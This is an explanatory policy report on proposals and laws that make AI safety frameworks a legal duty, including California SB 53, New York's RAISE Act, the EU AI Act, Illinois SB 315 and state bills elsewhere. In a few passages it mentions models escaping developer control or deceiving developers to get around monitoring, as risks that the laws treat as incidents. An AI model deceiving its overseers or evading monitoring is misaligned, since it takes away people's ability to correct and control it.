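# Proposals to make AI safety frameworks a legal duty outside California, New York and the European Union

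## What a safety framework is and what the first laws require

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds very capable AI models explains how it will find out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. Examples of such catastrophes include a biological weapon made with a model's help and a model escaping its developer's control. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since codified the practice, meaning they have made it a legal duty, each in its own way. Legislators in other US states, the US Congress, Britain and parts of Asia have considered whether to do the same.

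### Inside a framework

Most frameworks are a set of conditional promises. The developer first names a threshold, a capability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, such as giving someone with basic training real help in making a pathogen. The developer then runs evaluations, which are tests that indicate how close a model is to that threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer promises to apply mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering what gets through. Frameworks also cover the security of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. The governance part sets out who inside the company approves a release and who can stop one.

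The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, is a simple example. OpenAI scored each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of them cybersecurity. The company would not release a model that still scored high after mitigations, or further develop one that still scored critical. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy three months earlier, with a series of "AI Safety Levels" based on laboratory biosafety levels.

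### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks if they had not already done so. They included the large American developers, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More joined later. The Washington think tank CSIS counts 20 signatories in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

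The Frontier AI Safety Commitments remain a good short description of what a framework is for. In the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertakes to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and say how it will keep risk below them. The fourth commitment, the most demanding, is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep a risk below its threshold. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

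Nobody could enforce these commitments. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) found that by mid-2025 the leading companies published safety frameworks, usually with an account of risk levels and planned mitigations, but that practice varied from company to company. CSIS cites two harsher outside assessments. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers C or worse, and an index by the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and the graders chose their own criteria, so the letter grades deserve some caution. But the unevenness is hard to dispute, and it became the official reason for legislating. In the opening findings of California's law, legislators accepted that the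 major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

### Six separable duties

"Making frameworks mandatory" can mean several things, and a bill may include only some of them.

1. Write a framework. The developer must have a documented procedure for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.
2. Publish it, usually with permission to black out trade secrets and security details.
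3. Follow it. A developer that departs from its own document then breaks the law, even if nothing goes wrong.
4. Report incidents to a public authority within a fixed time.
5. Submit to outside checks, by an auditor or an agency with access to more than the published text.
6. Meet a minimum standard of content. In its weak form this is a list of topics that the framework must address. In its strong form it is a level of safety that the framework must achieve.

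Together, the third and sixth duties can discourage strict frameworks. If a law binds a developer to its own promises but sets no standard for them, a company with a strict framework carries a legal risk that a company with a vague one avoids. Publication partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and rival firms can see when a framework is vague, but that pressure comes from outside the statute.

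### California, New York and the European Union

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, went much further than the law the state later passed. The bill would have made developers liable for critical harms and required them to build in a means of full shutdown, as Phillips-Robins and Singer describe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), convened an expert group to work out a policy for frontier models. That group's report supplied the approach described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims.

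SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, put this into law. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. It has applied since January 1, 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, weight security and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. A frontier developer is large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each new model needs a transparency report that covers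 its intended uses and, for large developers, summarizes the risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

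New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same core as California's law because the state rewrote it to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the same ten topics as California's law, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California's law uses the word "approaches". The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its upkeep, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation.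 The bigger difference may turn out to be the office's power to make rules, including rules that require further disclosures. California's emergency office has no comparable general power. New York, however, dropped the whistleblower protections that California kept.

The European Union introduced frameworks less directly. According to CSIS, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against intrusion. The act gives almost no detail on how to do this. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail and commits signatories to a written safety framework. Companies that don't sign must still meet the four obligations and show how they do so by other means. The EU regime is the broadest of the three. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American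 figure, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models. Its list of risks also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Under the code, the deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms.

Of the six duties, the two American laws impose the first four and only the weak form of the sixth. Neither requires an outside audit; a developer need only describe how it uses third parties and disclose how far they were involved. Illinois, which became the third state with such a law in 2026, does require audits under SB 315. Neither of the first two laws has an equivalent of the fourth Seoul commitment. A developer in California may release a model it considers dangerous, provided its framework permits this and its public statements are truthful. But if its framework promises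 to hold such a model back, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, which the Seoul commitments did not do.

The duty to report incidents is also limited. In both states, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

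Defenders of this light design argue, reasonably, that lawmakers know too little to write detailed rules. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer and colleagues argue that early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed, while a disclosure law at least produces evidence for the next round. They do not think lawmakers should stop at SB 53. CSIS is less comfortable with the design and calls the measures that everyone accepts a lowest common denominator. The case for disclosure depends heavily on whether anyone uses the evidence. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

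### Preemption, federal floors and the life of a bill

All the state laws are vulnerable to federal preemption, meaning that they would lose their force if Congress validly decided that a federal rule replaces them. SB 53 does the same to local rules, overriding any that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Under a federal floor, Congress instead sets a minimum and leaves the states free to demand more, as it does with the minimum wage.

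In 2025 Congress considered preempting state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, is narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and would create federal framework duties much like California's. The laws most likely to be blocked are SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

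Supporters of preemption worry about a patchwork of state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it unifies the rules. The objection has less force for frontier laws than for most AI legislation, since New York copied California's text almost line by line. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states also let developers meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, this option covers incident reporting. No comprehensive federal law existed as of September 2026.

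After a member of the US Congress introduces a bill, a committee has to take it up, and most bills stall there. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes, and then the other chamber must pass the same text. In the Senate, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapse, and the current term ends on January 3, 2027. A discussion draft is at an earlier stage than a bill, because its sponsors have circulated the text for comment but have not introduced it.

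State bills follow much the same path, except that they go to a governor for signature, and they can change a good deal before becoming law. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but the version that takes effect in January has no such ban.

The main proposals and laws outside the three baseline jurisdictions began to appear in 2024:

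- July 2024: the British government promised, in the King's Speech, legislation for developers of the most powerful models.
- December 2024: South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.
- June 2025: Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, introduced Michigan's House Bill 4668, with annual outside audits.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
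- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315.
- By October 2026: Senator Maria Cantwell had put forward an outline for a federal frontier AI law.

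## Illinois Senate Bill 315, the third US state law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Illinois legislators took most of the text from California's law and several of the numbers from New York's, so the act covers the same few companies. Its best-known addition is an annual outside audit, the first in a US frontier AI law. Oddly, the duty to have a safety framework starts a year later than most of the act's other duties. In the same session, legislators also had before them a much stricter bill and one that would have shielded developers from lawsuits.

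### What developers must publish

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer, defined as in California, must write, publish and comply with a framework. The document has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
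3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
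9. internal governance to ensure that all this happens
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The act uses the same list and verb as California's law, and the verb is looser than New York's. Like both earlier laws, the act sets no minimum level of safety for frameworks, so a developer with weak mitigations complies if it describes them truthfully and applies them. The developer must review the framework every year and, as in California, publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If it redacts part of the text, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

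Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report needs to include only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. These summaries must be machine-readable, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says neither California's law nor New York's requires. The stated purpose is to help people verify claims about models. A common format should make summaries easier to compare, but it can't show whether the underlying tests were sound.

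The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

### What the state learns, and what stays confidential

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the act. Large developers must send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The act requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so these summaries may be the state's only information about a model that a company uses for months without releasing it. But the duty to send summaries does not itself require developers to assess the risk.

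All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to both the agency and the attorney general. They have 72 hours, as in New York, from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 72-hour deadline is easier to meet because a report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and the developer can amend it later.

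The definition of an incident comes from California, so here too a theft of model weights that injures nobody does not count.

The act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted audit reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so the public will see little of this material. The agency must instead produce an anonymized annual report, first due on January 1, 2029, two years after incident reporting starts. Legislators evidently meant to exempt whistleblowers' reports as well, but the clause covers employee reports made "under Section 30", while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court may well treat this as a drafting error and apply the exemption anyway, but an employee deciding whether to contact the state might prefer not to rely on that.

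### Registration, whistleblowers and fines

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. For a private company, the main owners are everyone who holds at least 5 percent or held that much in the previous five years. For a public company, the threshold is 50 percent. Developers share the agency's costs. The idea comes from New York, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. This is registration rather than licensing, since the act does not let the agency refuse a company because its models are dangerous.

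The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with directors and officers each quarter. California already requires such a channel, so Wilson Sonsini is more accurate in listing it among the provisions that closely track California's law than Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which presents it as going beyond California. Illinois does add access to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline and an amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act. The amendment may matter more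 than the hotline, because it protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith, not only safety staff.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. A large developer risks a penalty if it

- fails to publish or send a required document,
- makes a banned false statement,
- skips the audit,
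- fails to report an incident, or
- departs from its own framework.

Separately, the agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest companies it is negligible. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under the main clause, although they must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, and cities cannot pass their own frontier AI rules.

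Illinois also goes further than both models in letting a developer follow federal rules instead of state ones. The option covers the whole act, not just incident reporting. A developer counts as complying with the act to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard, which must include outside audits at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this route and then falls short of the federal standard violates Illinois law. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026), the Illinois attorney general could therefore end up enforcing federal requirements that the federal government had chosen not to enforce.

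### Which duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, under its last section. Only the framework duty in Section 10(a) and the audit duty in Section 10(d) have a later date.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Starts | Main model for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fees | Large developers | January 1, 2027 | New York |
| Transparency reports | All frontier developers, with more from large ones | January 1, 2027 | California; machine-readable summaries are new |
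| Summaries of internal-use risk | Large developers | January 1, 2027 | California |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 | California's definition, New York's deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; internal channel for large ones | January 1, 2027 | California |
| Ban on false statements | All frontier developers, with more for large ones | January 1, 2027 | California |
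| Safety framework | Large developers | January 1, 2028 | California |
| Annual audit | Large developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later | New |

Most law firms correctly date the framework duty to 2028, including Davis Wright Tremaine, Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). McDonald Hopkins gives only the 2027 date, so a reader would expect the framework duty a year early. A table in Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) wrongly puts transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection in 2028, so a company that relied on it could miss a 2027 reporting deadline.

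In 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarize the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, but it will not yet require them to have frameworks. The gap is small in practice because California and New York will both require frameworks from the same companies by then.

The duty to comply with a framework starts in 2028, but the clause penalizing a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" doesn't include that date. This leaves some doubt about whether the attorney general could fine a company in 2027 for breaking the framework it wrote for California. The company would reply that Illinois imposes no duty to comply until 2028, which seems the more natural reading. But a company that falsely claimed in 2027 to be following its framework would already be breaking Illinois law.

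### A California copy and a stricter alternative

An earlier attempt in Illinois, House bill HB 3506, would have required a published safety protocol, a risk report every 90 days and a yearly outside audit. It went back to the Rules Committee in April 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). Legislators then filed five bills on frontier models within a week in early 2026.

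Two of the Illinois bills largely followed California's SB 53. SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), is so close to SB 53 that its clause on federal standards still refers to incident reports "to the State of California". It had the same 15-day reporting deadline and $1 million cap on fines, and it included a plan for a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored it. A similar House bill, HB 4799, never got beyond the Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026).

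Edly-Allen also sponsored SB 3261, which had the same title and synopsis as Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705. Their proposal went much further than SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705) would have barred a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It would also have required the developer's plan to be good enough to prevent such risk if the company followed it. SB 315 sets no such minimum standard of safety. HB 4705 also counted the theft or accidental release of model weights as an incident, even if it caused no injury. It also covered chatbots that minors were likely to use, if the service had at least a million monthly users and the provider had at least $25 million in revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported SB 3261.

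HB 4705 went back to the Rules Committee in March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026). By late April, SB 3261 had not advanced beyond the Senate's panel on AI and social media (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026).

### SB 3444 and protection from liability

OpenAI backed a different bill, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on February 4. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offers the trade that its critics described. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A negligent developer that had published both documents would therefore have been protected. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused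 by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The conditions were light. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it would have kept the shield even if it broke a promise to monitor the model afterwards. It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements under the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The act would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it.

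Under SB 3444, Illinois would have given up negligence claims over the worst accidents in return for documents that largely existed already. California already required the largest developers to publish them, and another clause of the bill counted compliance with a substantially similar framework in another state as compliance in Illinois. Such a trade is defensible in principle, because a shield from lawsuits after a disaster could be worth billions of dollars to a developer and so might encourage publication more strongly than a $1 million fine.

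PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support as a shift from defending itself against restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. Experts who spoke to Fortune thought the bill was weak and unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, also thought it was unlikely to pass. He told WIRED that in the group's own poll, 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (quoted in Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). As Wisor described it, the poll question was about exemption in general rather than a conditional shield, so the figure probably overstates opposition to this bill. Wisor and the experts were right about the bill's chances, as SB 3444 never left committee and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois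 General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### How SB 315 passed

The Senate had passed SB 315 one day earlier. The bill began in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "Business-Tech" and sat idle for a year. On May 5, Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) described Senate talks on a "frontier safety" framework close to the California and New York laws, intended to set a common standard across large Democratic-led states. Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11.

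The final text closely follows SB 3312 and keeps its title. It adds New York's registration, deadline and fines, and corrects a stray reference to California. The outside audit had appeared in HB 3506 and in the two stricter 2026 bills. The final text omits the child-safety rules from those two bills and the ban on unreasonably dangerous models.

The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill on May 21, and the House voted 110 to 0 for it on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its co-sponsors came from both parties and included Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444. Some of this agreement came from late amendments, which addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic, the emergency agency and others, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. The amendments clarified who could conduct an audit,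 what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also ruled out private lawsuits and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, though in the final text the later date applies only to the framework and the audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic had backed rival bills in April. By July both approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026). Their approval is only weak evidence that the law is a good one, because they had little financial reason to oppose it. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need no significant new spending for more than a year.

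Trade groups were less pleased. In a statement carried by Capitol Fax, Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, acknowledged that the session's AI bills addressed real concerns and that solutions were needed. The usual business objection to a state law like this is that it adds another set of rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork and note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit may leave SB 315 more exposed to a federal challenge than the two earlier state laws.

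Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws are so similar that together they amount to a national standard in practice. This is convincing for frameworks and transparency reports, because one set of documents should serve all three states with modest changes. It is less convincing for administration, because a developer must deal with a different agency in each state, register in two of them and pay for an audit in one.

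Pritzker argued that states had to act because the federal government would not. At the signing, the governor said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were captive to interests that profit from an unregulated industry, Capitol News Illinois reported. That charge is somewhat at odds with the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the law was written to regulate, approved of it.

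## Bills in Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

Legislators in at least five other states have tried to make AI safety frameworks a legal duty, as Illinois did. Michigan's bill came first, in June 2025, and stalled in committee. Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee took up bills in early 2026 that would have required a child protection plan for chatbots as well as a safety framework, and all three failed. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a framework duty as part of a large economic development bill, which then went into negotiations with the House. Few legislators openly opposed the bills. Committees in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee approved theirs without a no vote, and Tennessee's House passed its bill 94 to 0.

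| Bill | Lead sponsor | Who would need a child protection plan | Furthest point | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Rep. Sarah Lightner (R) | Nobody | Approved by one House committee, September 2025 | In a second House committee at its last recorded action |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Sen. Barry Finegold (D) | Nobody | Framework duty passed the Senate in a larger bill, July 2026 | Conference committee is the last confirmed step |
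| Utah HB 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia (R) | Large frontier developers that run a popular chatbot | House floor, February 2026 | Dead since March 6 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Sen. Tanya Storer | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue | Approved by committee, which replaced the whole text | Dead since April 17 |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Rep. Jason Zachary (R) | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue | Passed the House, April 2026 | Dead since April |

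### Michigan's early bill

Sarah Lightner introduced Michigan's House Bill 4668 on June 24, 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, and its text resembles older proposals. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, say it is closer to the original version of New York's RAISE Act. The bill lacks that version's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

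The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require large developers, defined by their spending on computing power, to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol". The protocol would have to give the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, any justification for them, and what the developer will do if a model passes one. This is closer to the Seoul commitments than California's law is, because that law requires a developer to describe how it approaches thresholds but not what it will do at each one. The developer would also have to say which parts of the protocol contain enough scientific detail for outsiders to assess its methods.

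The most demanding duty in Lightner's bill is a public report every 90 days. For each type of critical risk, the developer must assess whichever of its models would be most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not", and update that assessment when it changes. California keeps its summaries of internal-use risk confidential, but under this bill the public would learn roughly how dangerous a company's unreleased models were, after a delay of at least 30 days.

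Other parts of the bill are weaker. It requires a yearly outside audit but does not require developers to report incidents to the state. A developer's protocol need only describe when the developer would report an incident and to whom. The whistleblower rules cover contractors and unpaid advisers, but they protect only reports to the authorities about a critical risk, not reports that the company has broken the law. An employee has 90 days to sue. The fine for retaliation is at most $500, which is trivial for a company that spends $100 million a year on computing. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the main duties, and could ask a court for an injunction if a developer's activities posed an imminent critical risk.

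It is not entirely clear why the bill stalled. Within weeks of its introduction, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that it had support from both parties but was likely to face trouble. LegiPlex (2025), a bill tracker, shows that a committee approved the bill on September 11, 2025, and that the House sent it to another committee a week later. It lists no action after that. Republicans control Michigan's House and Democrats its Senate, which makes any bill harder to pass, but that can't be the whole explanation because this bill stalled in the House, where Lightner's own party has the majority.

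The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* makes the free-market objection that such rules would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to China or other Asian economies. The think tank was also criticizing Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, which would create new felonies and mandatory prison sentences for criminal uses of AI. The prediction is a weak argument against HB 4668 alone, because the few companies that spend enough to be covered are based outside Michigan, and most of them now have similar duties in California. HB 4668 was still in committee on January 1, 2026, its planned start date, and it will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends this month.

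### Massachusetts

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, had a bill on AI safety and economic development before the legislature in 2025. On October 16, a committee replaced it with S. 2630, 17 days after Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. The new bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), is a near copy of the California law, with the same ten framework topics, revenue test, 15-day reporting deadline and $1 million cap on penalties. California's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, became "MassCompute". The main changes are that incident reports would go to the attorney general and that a new state fund would give grants to AI companies and researchers.

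The drafters also made a copying error by leaving out the heading of the section on incident reporting, so its text falls under Section 2 with the framework duties. A developer that follows an approved federal standard for incident reporting is "deemed in compliance with this section". In California's law, that phrase covers only incident reporting. Under S. 2630, a company could argue that it also covers the framework duties, although a court might not agree.

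S. 2630 did not advance on its own. Its provisions moved into an economic development package in 2026, where they became much stricter. On July 1, two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to a joint committee to oppose the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" in Section 106 of H 5227, which takes its title from S. 2630. CCIA and SIIA (2026) said they supported "thoughtful and workable" AI governance but objected to state rules on digital services that cross state lines.

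In the House, Representative Mark Cusack proposed a longer version. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would require

- a named corporate officer responsible for the framework,
- a yearly statement certifying that the developer complies with it,
- a public risk report at least every 180 days,
- an annual compliance audit, and
- an evaluation of the models themselves by an independent expert at least every 180 days.

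The risk report must give the public enough information to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk "as if the public had access to all of the same information" as the developer. This standard is unusually high and, read literally, would be very hard to satisfy, because the same amendment lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. Cusack's text also counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which closes one of the gaps in California's law. CCIA and SIIA (2026) opposed the amendment in a letter to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, and said its audit rules raised "significant practical and implementation concerns".

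The Massachusetts House passed its economic development package on July 8 by 148 votes to 2. The Senate passed a different version shortly after midnight on July 24. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) says senators attached the AI rules to the package, which suggests that the House version did not contain them. According to the Massachusetts Senate's press release *Economic Development Bill* (2026), large developers would need frameworks, and the attorney general could sue those that broke the rules. An amendment from Senator Michael Rush added outside compliance audits and independent safety testing every four months, to look for catastrophic risks that remain after a developer's own precautions. The amendment's text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), also defines which safety staff the whistleblower rules would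 cover.

The Massachusetts proposal goes well beyond Illinois, which does not require outside testing of the models. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) calls the proposed safeguards the most stringent of any state and reports that OpenAI objects. OpenAI had approved of SB 315 in Illinois a month earlier, so it presumably objects to having rules that differ from those of other states.

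On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's version, and the two chambers appointed three negotiators each, including Senator Finegold and Representative Michlewitz (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, 2026, legislative history). In earlier sessions the deadline for a deal would have been the next day, but new rules let legislators hold formal votes on such compromises later in the year (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026).

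The last confirmed step is that the negotiators were appointed. Final passage requires a recorded vote because the package authorizes borrowing, and Katzen (2026) reported in *Beacon Hill Roll Call* that neither chamber held one in the last week of November. The current legislature's term ends in early January. The package also includes housing rules, a ban on cryptocurrency kiosks and a return of happy hour, so the framework duty could pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with AI.

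### What a child protection plan must contain

The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills have so much in common that they must share a source. All three pair a "public safety plan", which is a safety framework under another name, with a plan for protecting minors who use chatbots. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) is a good example. A large frontier developer that runs a chatbot would have to describe "in detail" how it

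1. builds national, international and industry standards into the plan,
2. assesses risks to child safety,
3. applies mitigations in light of those assessments,
4. uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations,
5. updates the plan, and decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures,
6. identifies and responds to child safety incidents, and
7. runs its internal governance to ensure that all this happens.

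The duty would apply only to chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users. The company would have to publish summaries of its child safety assessments and their results before putting a new or substantially modified model into such a chatbot.

A child safety risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that would count, if a human did it, as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The definition includes self-harm. Comparing the chatbot to a human avoids the question of whether software can have intent. But the company would still have to predict how a court would judge a person who wrote the same words to the same child, which is hard to do in advance for millions of conversations.

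Six of the seven topics come from California's list of ten. The seventh, a plain assessment of risks, replaces California's requirement on thresholds. The plan need not cover the review of risks before a release, the security of model weights or internal use. Omitting internal use makes sense, since children don't use unreleased models. The lack of thresholds is a bigger loss, because a company could comply without saying what level of risk to children would keep it from releasing a chatbot.

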